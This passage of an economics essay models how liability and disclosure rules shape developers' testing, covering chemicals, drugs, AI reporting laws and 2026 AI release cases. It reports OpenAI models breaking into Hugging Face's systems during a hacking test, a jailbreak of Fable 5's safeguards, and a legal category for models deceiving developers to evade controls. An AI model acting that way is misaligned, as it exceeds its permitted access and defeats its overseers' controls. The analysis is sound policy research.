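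Court decisions are rarely so predictable. If a court decides with probability *s* that an untested developer should have known, the expected payoff without a test is 47 − 9*s*. A free test is then worthwhile if *s* is above 22%, and a test that costs 3 is worthwhile if *s* is above 56%.

A noisy test makes the problem worse, because a false alarm also puts the developer on notice. With the usual detection rate of 0.80 and false-alarm rate of 0.10, the developer would cancel every product that failed, including the 9% of all products that are safe but fail. Its expected payoff would be 40.9, which is 6.1 less than without the test. Excusing developers from damages when a tested product turns out bad would recover only 0.6 of the 6.1, because few bad products pass.

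The ability to repair a fault has a larger effect. If the developer could fix a bad product for 20, a perfect test would raise its payoff from 47 to 48. In this example, testing raises the payoff as long as a repair costs less than the 30 in damages it avoids. A penalty for knowledge is therefore most likely to deter tests for faults that the developer doesn't know how to fix.

#### What counts as knowledge

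*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) describes American law on slow-acting poisons, which resembles the first row of the table. People who sue a manufacturer must show that its product probably caused their illness, which often takes research that only the manufacturer is in a position to do. A manufacturer that does no research can generally avoid liability, while one that finds a danger produces evidence that victims can use against it. Wagner adds that courts do not reliably protect manufacturers that test thoroughly.

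Wagner's *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) proposes making companies investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. This would move them from the top of the table towards the bottom.

Negligence law already gives developers some reason to test before release. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts ask what would have been reasonable, which may be more than companies usually do. In 1932, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver. Most tugboats did not have one, but the court found fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable for skipping an inexpensive test that its competitors also skip.

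A developer might also run a test but avoid leaving a record of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice warning companies that if engineers report possible design faults by email, an opposing lawyer could use the emails in court. The paper cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, decided on appeal in 1981, as a case in which internal communication about risks counted against a company.

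Records can also help a developer. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security, including work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough documentation can greatly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. Records help a developer that acted on what it found, but harm one that found a danger and went ahead.

### Fines for hiding results

The effect of a duty to publish test results depends on how well it is enforced, but stricter enforcement can discourage testing. In *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017), a developer chooses whether to run a test that may be inconclusive. If the developer publishes nothing, an agency inspects the product. If the inspection reveals that the product is bad, the agency fines the developer if it hid a bad test result.

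Suppose the developer's profit is 100 times the square of the probability buyers assign to the product being good. The prior probability is 0.25. A test costs 15 and gives a conclusive result three times in four. The fine is 1,600, but an inspection detects a bad product only 2.5% of the time.

| | No enforcement | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test that buyers do not expect | 17.6 | 14.0 |
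| Does the developer test? | Yes | No |
| Developer's expected payoff in equilibrium | 4.2 | 6.4 |

Without enforcement, the developer publishes good results and hides bad ones. Enforcement would make it publish the bad ones too, because the expected fine for hiding one is 40, far more than it could gain by hiding it. The test would then be worth less to the developer than it costs, so the developer wouldn't run it and the agency would get no results.

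The developer gains from enforcement because, once testing is no longer profitable, buyers don't expect it to have tested and stop treating its silence as a bad sign.

Some developers still test when the disclosure duty is enforced. In Dahm and colleagues' version of this example, developers with priors between 0.21 and 0.88 test without enforcement, and those with priors between 0.28 and 0.81 test with it. A developer near the top of the narrower range still hides some bad results, because it has more to lose by admitting that its product is bad.

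More frequent detection doesn't always make developers more honest either. When inspectors find nothing, buyers become more confident in the product, which makes hiding a bad result more rewarding. In another of the paper's examples, the fine must rise to keep developers honest when the chance of detection rises from about 46% to 88%. Dahm and colleagues conclude that an agency may do better to tolerate some hidden results, even if stricter monitoring would cost it nothing.

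#### Damages paid to buyers

The effect of a penalty also depends on who receives it. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a seller that must compensate buyers if they discover that it hid information. The damages are a multiple of the amount buyers overpaid, and raising them can lead sellers to hide more.

In the earlier example based on Golding's model, a quarter of tests were inconclusive. Buyers paid 1/3 for a product without a published result, and developers hid every result below 1/3. Now suppose buyers discover half of all hidden results, and the developer must then refund the overpayment.

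Buyers will pay more for such a product, because they may get some of their money back. The price rises to 0.387, so developers also hide results between 1/3 and 0.387. The share of products with a hidden result rises from 25% to 29%.

The threat of damages does not stop the developer from hiding any result that would lower its price, because the expected damages are only half of what it gains by hiding the result. This changes only if the chance of discovery multiplied by the damages multiple exceeds 1, because the expected damages are then larger than the gain. Dye notes that in lawsuits over hidden financial information, investors usually recover much less than they lost.

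Dye assumes that information reaches the seller by chance. If developers choose whether to test, damages of this kind also make testing less attractive. When buyers expect every developer to test, a test in the example is worth 0.167 without damages and 0.113 with them. If a test costs 0.15, the damages make it no longer worth running, which removes the expectation trap and raises each developer's payoff from 0.35 to 0.50.

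### Do companies avoid tests?

American chemical companies have long had to report dangers they know about, but they have had no general duty to look for dangers in most of their products. Wagner uses a 1984 study by the US National Research Council to show how little testing anyone had done.

| Substances | Enough data for at least a partial hazard assessment | No toxicity data |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their inactive ingredients | 36% | 25% |
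| Pesticides and their inert ingredients | 34% | 38% |
| Food additives | 19% | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 16% | 56% |
| Other chemicals, at least 1 million pounds a year | 11% | 78% |
| Other chemicals, less than 1 million pounds a year | 12% | 76% |
| Other chemicals, production unknown | 10% | 82% |

The last three rows cover an estimated 48,523 chemicals, about 80% of which had no toxicity data. Wagner also reports that a partial assessment was possible for 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs. Those figures do not match the breakdown, and may cover only substances that had already undergone some minimum testing. On either set of figures, companies tested far more where the law required testing before sale.

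Thirteen years later, the Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) reported that the most basic safety facts were still unavailable for most of the important chemicals in American commerce. The fund campaigns for stricter environmental rules, but it based the study on a random sample of chemicals.

The Toxic Substances Control Act gave chemical companies a reason not to look for dangers in their products. A company that reported a danger could expect regulators to demand more tests or restrict its product, while one with nothing to report would probably escape their attention. Only about 17% of the notices companies had to file before making a new chemical contained any information on long-term safety. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, finds the same pattern in environmental law more widely, where regulators tend to respond to bad news with fines and further restrictions.

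#### Other explanations

The lack of data may have causes other than companies' fear of what tests might find. By the mid-1990s, testing whether a chemical could cause cancer cost $2 million to $4 million. Competitors that make the same chemical can use the results for free, and buyers seldom reward a company for testing, partly because they tend to assume that products are safe. Wagner also cites a study of nine companies in which responsibility for safety was so divided that managers could wrongly assume someone else had done the tests.

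Cost alone doesn't explain the pattern well. The National Research Council found no more testing of chemicals made in large amounts than of other chemicals, even though a test costs the same however much a company sells and is therefore easier for a large producer to afford. Large producers may have more to fear from lawsuits, which would offset this advantage, but another possible explanation is that they have more competitors waiting to use their results.

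Some companies probably had results they did not report. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to audit their compliance with the duty to report substantial risks, and by 1996 it had settled with 123 of them. Missing public data can therefore indicate secrecy as well as ignorance.

Wagner found no earlier attempt to measure how liability affects testing for slow-acting harms. The comparison between regulated and unregulated chemicals shows that a duty to test leads companies to test, but not how much more they would test if courts stopped penalising them for knowing about risks.

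Before the law changed in 2016, EPA decided whether a new chemical was risky in only about 20% of cases and let the rest go to market without a decision. It must now decide in every case, so a company with no data can no longer count on escaping review. The agency can also order tests of existing chemicals.

#### Drug trials

Drug companies must run trials to get approval, so the law mainly affects what they publish and how much they study a drug after it goes on sale. Since 2007, American law has required companies to post results within a year of completing a trial that has at least one site in the United States. Dahm and colleagues report that the fine for failing to do so can reach $10,000 a day, but that regulators rarely impose it.

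Public trial registers show that a trial took place, so a company cannot hide a bad result by claiming it never ran the trial. Dahm and colleagues describe an earlier model of theirs in which a register combined with a voluntary database of results leads to full disclosure, because a company without a result can prove that it has none. In the model, such rules can also deter some trials, because companies can no longer hide bad results.

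Research on a drug already on sale can hurt the company that sells it. For example, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx worldwide in 2004 after a trial linked at least 18 months of use to a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. It later emerged that Merck had failed to warn of the drug's dangers before the withdrawal.

Polinsky and Shavell cite an estimate that the 20 largest drug makers spent $800 million in 2003 on monitoring the safety of approved drugs. The industry spent $51.3 billion on research and development in 2005, most of it on testing. The gap is consistent with companies avoiding studies that could only bring bad news, but spending before approval would be higher anyway, because those trials also have to show that a drug works and many drugs never reach the market.

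### What AI laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that the three laws define these incidents identically. Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, ranging from an injury to more than $1 billion in damage. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

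These reporting duties do not require a developer to run any test. The fourth kind of incident excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it. A developer can therefore test a model for deception without having to report what it finds as an incident, which removes one reason to avoid the test.

The exclusion does not clearly cover unexpected behavior in other tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability, but OpenAI had not designed the test to make them attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena still doubt that the state laws required a report, mainly because it is unclear whether the breach showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

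The effect of a reporting duty depends on what triggers the duty. The developer in the earlier example earns 50, pays 30 for an unknown fault and would pay 120 for a known one. Suppose outside scrutiny also costs it 20 per report.

| Rule | Payoff without a test | Payoff with a test |
|---|---|---|
| No reporting duty | 47 | 45 |
| Report every dangerous test result | 47 | 43 |
| Report every release of a bad product, once it does harm | 45 | 45 |
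| Courts charge developers that should have known, with no reporting duty | 38 | 45 |

A duty to report test results makes testing less attractive, because only a developer that tests has anything to report. A duty to report harm encourages testing, because testing helps the developer avoid the harm. The state laws mostly require reports of harm, but their threshold is so high that the effect is probably small. If only one bad product in ten caused a reportable incident, an untested release would be worth 46.8, still more than the 45 from testing.

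Arnold and Llerena warn that if a developer has to report only what it finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for that assessment, the developer has a reason to skip it or do it badly. They suggest combining reporting duties with minimum requirements for the assessment, and letting companies submit anonymous, combined reports so that finding a risk would hurt them less.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to carry out internal risk assessments as well as report on them, but only partly requires independent assessments, according to a February 2025 comparison by Casper and colleagues. In the example, a developer that had to test and report dangerous results would get 43, compared with 47 if it were free to release untested. If the duty to test also led courts to decide that a developer that hadn't tested should have known about a fault, it would get only 38 by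 releasing untested, and so would have good reason to comply.

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A developer's own tests could bring a model into this category, because the definition refers to capabilities measured by benchmarks and other technical tools. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act also presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can't escape the rules above that level simply by not measuring what its model can do, but it might still prefer not to test a model that falls below it.

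Casper and colleagues found no US federal requirement in early 2025 for developers to assess the risks of their models or report incidents, and the bills in Congress that they listed were only drafts. Amodei has since proposed mandatory federal tests and a government power to block dangerous models. If Congress adopted such a law and the tests were perfectly accurate, the power to block would not itself lower the payoff of the developer in the example, because the developer would cancel a bad product anyway. With the usual error rates, the payoff would be 40.9, and much of the loss would come from safe products that failed the tests by mistake.

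## What AI developers' release decisions revealed in 2025 and 2026

US law left AI developers largely free to decide what to test and publish in 2025 and 2026, so their release decisions give some idea of how outsiders react to what a developer learns. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model from general sale because of its test results. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models, though apparently not because of the company's own pre-release test results.

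### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after spending 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It had never done such a check before. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's system card, the company decided against general release largely because of these abilities.

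Instead, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. The programme, Project Glasswing, had 12 launch partners (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations and promised up to $100 million in free use.

No binding release rule required this decision. According to the system card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model either, and Anthropic still judged those risks to be low. The test result therefore had the kind of value Good's theorem describes, because it changed Anthropic's decision when Anthropic was free to ignore it.

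Anthropic did not fully control when outsiders learned about the model's risks. A draft blog post describing them leaked before the announcement, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. A developer that counts on keeping a result private has to allow for the possibility of a leak.

### Two messages in one result

News that a model can break into computers shows outsiders that the model is risky and that its developer is probably ahead of its competitors. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to the model's general skill with complex software, which is what many customers pay for. A company therefore can't easily disclose the risk and its lead separately.

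Suppose a model is worth 100 points to its developer. Publishing a dangerous-capability result would attract customers worth another 30 points, but there is a 60% chance that the government would respond with restrictions that reduce the developer's payoff by 60. The expected payoff from publishing is then 100 + 30 − 36 = 94, less than the 100 from staying silent. If the developer could also show that its safeguards work, and this halved the chance of restrictions, its expected payoff would be 112. A safeguard test mainly provides evidence about risk, so it can reassure a government without hiding the developer's lead.

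Both messages about Mythos Preview reached governments. Herrera and Nolan report that foreign governments and businesses panicked and clamoured for access so they could secure their own software. The Center for American Progress traces the US president's June executive order on AI to the April announcement. The order set up a voluntary system for sharing models with the government before release.

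Customers' reactions are harder to interpret. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. The later Mythos 5.2, which is still available only to vetted users, starts at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The earlier model's higher prices may have reflected Anthropic's lead in April, but that model may also have cost more to run.

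Investors still backed Anthropic, which by mid-June had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. They may have valued the lead that Mythos Preview revealed, or revenue unrelated to the model. Anthropic's shares weren't publicly traded, so there was no daily price that might have helped distinguish between these explanations.

The evidence on how rivals respond is the weakest. After the June order, Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, but this was a response to the danger. A rival that sped up its work because Anthropic was ahead would have had little reason to announce it. The cases therefore neither support nor refute a central assumption of the release game, that good news about one company's product brings in competitors.

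### What prompted the order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a few Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

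Officials and companies have since given several explanations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with White House officials on 11 June, and then spoke to the Treasury secretary. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

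Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds, a power over emerging technologies and a power to stop diversion to military intelligence, and neither depends on a failed safety test. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

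Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, citing a person familiar with the decision. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties had already sent Lutnick a letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), asking which technical evaluations the order was based on and whether other models had the same ability.

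Amazon's finding was probably the immediate trigger. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, blamed the same jailbreak and alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it. But Amazon found the jailbreak after the release. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and had found no method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

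The order therefore applied to a product that, by this account, had passed its tests. In the earlier model of a regulator with a threshold, a pass raises the regulator's confidence and secures approval, but here the approval lasted only three days. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tried could produce the one demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak should barely have changed anyone's estimate of the danger. Officials may have known something that Anthropic did not, or they may have reacted to the existence of a jailbreak without considering how much it added to the danger.

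#### Would less testing have prevented it?

Skipping the tests of Fable 5's safeguards would not have protected Anthropic, because Amazon needed only the released product to find the bypass. The April result more plausibly hurt the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic when it added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. If Anthropic had never tested for hacking ability or announced what it found, officials might have paid less attention to a minor jailbreak.

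An attack might also have revealed the ability. Nobody can know what Anthropic would have earned if it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April without the test. Sales would have started sooner, but a serious attack could have led to lawsuits or a longer ban. The June withdrawal is a cost of testing only if it would not have happened without the test, and nobody can determine that from the valuation or any later sales figure.

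Further testing probably helped end the withdrawal. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It says that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

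The order also affected companies that had no part in it. A technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Evidence about one developer's product can therefore lower its rivals' payoffs too, just as one drug's failure can cast doubt on others with the same mechanism.

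### Restricted releases and delays

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release.

A government request to limit a model's release makes it harder to infer anything about the model from how its developer releases it. Suppose that 20% of new models have a dangerous ability, and that developers acting on their own would restrict 90% of those and 10% of the rest. An outsider who saw a restricted release would conclude that the model was 69% likely to be dangerous. If the government also asked for limits on half of the models that developers would otherwise have released widely, whatever their abilities, the outsider would put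 that likelihood at only 30%.

Delays are just as ambiguous. For example, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to work on security and alignment. A rival that saw only a later launch could not have told whether the cause was this work, a failed release test or a shortage of computing power. The delay also fits poorly into models in which a developer tests a finished product and then decides whether to sell it, because the product did not yet exist.

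### What the tests took

Anthropic says that in the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this hurt it with customers.

The safeguards also blocked some legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the filter it added after the June order flags harmless coding requests more often. A test that leads to a repair can therefore keep costing the developer money after release. The earlier example leaves out this cost because it assumes that the 20-point repair did no other damage.

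Outside testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach a cap on their usage, researchers told Axios. More money wouldn't solve this if the developer decides how much access to give. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues for outside tests during training because a misaligned model could already do harm then. Earlier tests might also delay the release less, since the developer would still be working on the product.

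Under the June executive order, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. In the earlier race, where a rival had a 5% chance of releasing each week, 30 days of delay would reduce the value of a safe product from 100 points to about 88. The loss would be smaller if the government tested while the developer was still running its own tests. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government can restrict their models if they don't give it early access. That threat makes sharing a model more attractive if officials treat tested models more favorably than untested ones.

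### Release rules that depend on rivals

A developer's own rules can become less strict when a rival releases first. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

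Such a clause is meant to reduce what a developer loses under a binding rule, but it may help little. The developer that is 99% sure its product is safe loses 5.9 points under a rule against releasing products that fail testing. If a rival has already released, a safe product is worth only 40 points instead of 100. Releasing products that failed would then earn 3.96 points from the safe ones and lose 4 from the unsafe ones, so the developer would not want to use the exception. If coming second were worth 70 points, the exception would be worth about 2.9.

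The clause also creates a problem for other developers, because if each may relax its rules after another does, one careless release can lead several companies to loosen theirs. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview and the limits on GPT-5.6 don't show whether this happens, because both companies restricted access and neither cited a rival's release as a reason to relax its safeguards.

Anthropic has also moved away from fixed levels of protection. Earlier versions of its policy required it to decide whether each model needed a particular set of safeguards. Since February 2026, it has put more weight on an overall assessment of risk. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it must explain publicly how the new model changes that assessment. The policy change gives managers more freedom to act on their own judgement of a test result, but makes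 their decisions harder for outsiders to predict.

### Missing results and outside testers

In 2025, companies published far less than the full disclosure that unravelling predicts. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tests of what a model can do before its developer adds safeguards from tests of whether the safeguards work. It compares the reports on several models that were then current or slightly older.

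| Developer and model | What the developer had published |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Results from before and after safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Results from before safeguards |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Results from after safeguards |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | A brief statement that it had found no meaningful help to attackers |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | Basic results from after safeguards |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No safety results |

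The gaps matter because either kind of result is hard to interpret alone. A model that refuses no dangerous requests may still be harmless because it knows too little to help. A finished product may also look safe because its model is weak, and then the result doesn't show whether the same safeguards would hold in a stronger model. In terms of the two messages, results from before safeguards are added mainly show how capable the model is, and results from afterward show how much of that ability users can reach.

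Bowen and colleagues filled some of the gaps themselves by asking four models multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, then turning the questions into requests that someone building a weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the other three models each complied with fewer than 15%. The multiple-choice questions were only a rough substitute for testing the models without safeguards, which the researchers could not do.

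A developer gains less from hiding a result when outsiders can reproduce it. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of Mythos Preview, which became the first model to complete the institute's simulated network break-in from start to finish. Such evaluations weaken the assumption, common to the models of disclosure, that buyers learn only what the seller tells them. But the assumption still partly holds for tests before release, which need the developer's permission. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers have to "stay on their good side". A tester that fears losing access may hesitate to publish bad news, so its silence should reassure outsiders less.

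### A model of early access for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the choice that Anthropic faced with Mythos Preview. In the paper, a laboratory has a new model that helps both defenders and attackers. It can release the model to everyone at once, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders *W* weeks before attackers.

Defenders then race attackers to deal with the same software flaws. An attacker must find a flaw and write code to exploit it. A defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. In each week, a step succeeds with a probability that depends on which AI model that side has, so a step with a probability of κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding up the steps for one flaw gives these averages:

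| Who has which model | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the older Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving Mythos Preview to both sides speeds up the attacker more than the defender, while giving it only to the defender lets the patch come before the exploit. The full model also accounts for the fact that an attacker can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and that a defender may have to deal with several flaws at once.

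The laboratory's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a cost for each week that it withholds the model from attackers. With two flaws and a weekly cost of 0.05, this payoff is highest when defenders get a 24-week head start. Compared with immediate release, the head start raises the defenders' welfare by 3.48, where 1 is the damage from exploiting an unpatched flaw for a week. The delay subtracts 1.2, so the laboratory's payoff rises by 2.28. The frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.27.

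#### Whose payoff is it?

This calculation assumes that the laboratory values harm to defenders as much as they do. The laboratory would need to count at least 34% of the defenders' gain for the 24-week head start to be worth its cost, although it might still choose a shorter one. Landolt and colleagues recognise that a laboratory's own costs may lead it to choose a shorter head start than is best for society. They could not measure the cost of delay from public data, so they tried a range of values. They leave competition between laboratories to future work.

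The success rates are also uncertain. Landolt and colleagues took them from a panel of five simulated security experts, all played by the AI model GPT-5.1. When they varied the rates within the panel's range of answers, early access for defenders was best in 95% of cases for Mythos Preview, with a median head start of 12 weeks for a single flaw. The simulated experts may share errors, as AI judges often do, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

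The model also leaves out testing, because it assumes the laboratory already knows how capable its product is. Yet the best policy depends on that capability. For the smaller step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, early access for defenders was best in only 80% of cases. Testing could therefore be valuable to a laboratory that cares about defenders, because it can show when a head start is worth the delay.

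The case supports part of the model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used early access to find and fix 271 flaws, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. But about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards meant to keep the hacking ability from the public, and continued to restrict the versions with fewer safeguards, rather than releasing the same product to everyone after a delay. The model does not include this option. In the model, the laboratory alone also decides who has access, which the June order contradicts.

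#### When attackers have other routes

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds the possibility that attackers can obtain a similar model elsewhere, which would make defenders' head start worth less. Early access gives defenders an exclusive advantage only if they put protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute.

If defenders deploy at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and public release comes after a time τ, the probability of success is

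μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

In Commey's main example, attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year, or after about 13 months on average. Suppose defenders need three months on average, so μ is 4 per year. A 168-day head start then succeeds about 73% of the time, and a nine-week one about 46% of the time. Anthropic found that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. Substitutes therefore already existed for that task, and withholding Fable 5 would have done little to delay attackers. Substitutes may not have existed for Mythos Preview's more advanced hacking.

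### Silence between releases

AI companies often publish little for a while and then announce a major model. In the disclosure models, buyers treat silence as a sign of bad news, but *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) describes a kind of silence that they should not take as bad news.

In the model, a company knows how good its technology is, and outsiders learn about it from noisy test results published at random times. The company can make a cheap, easily reversed improvement, called a *patch*, or a costly one that is harder to reverse, called a *pivot*, such as switching to a new underlying model. It also chooses how often to publish, and outsiders can see when it has stopped. When a major decision is near, the company does best to stop publishing briefly so that a chance result doesn't shift outsiders' opinion just before it acts.

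Because the company has announced the rule in advance, buyers don't suspect it of hiding a bad result when it goes quiet. But if the rule depends on the company's private information, buyers can still infer from the silence that the company has reached the range where the rule applies. Buhai deals with this by making the range so narrow that the silence reveals almost nothing new.

The cases offer little support for the assumption that outsiders know why a company is quiet. Anthropic's leaked draft revealed a model it had not yet announced, and outsiders had no posted rule for interpreting the company's earlier silence. If buyers can't tell a planned quiet period from a concealed failure, the developer is again in the position of a seller with a hidden test.

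Buhai proposes testing the theory against what companies publish. Before a major release, the number of published results and the spread of their figures should fall, then jump at the release. Small improvements should become more frequent after a major release, and performance should cluster around two levels, one following patches and one following pivots. If companies publish as much as usual or more before major releases, after accounting for differences between companies and seasons, the prediction that they publish less is wrong. A researcher could check this from release notes and safety reports, without data on company earnings.
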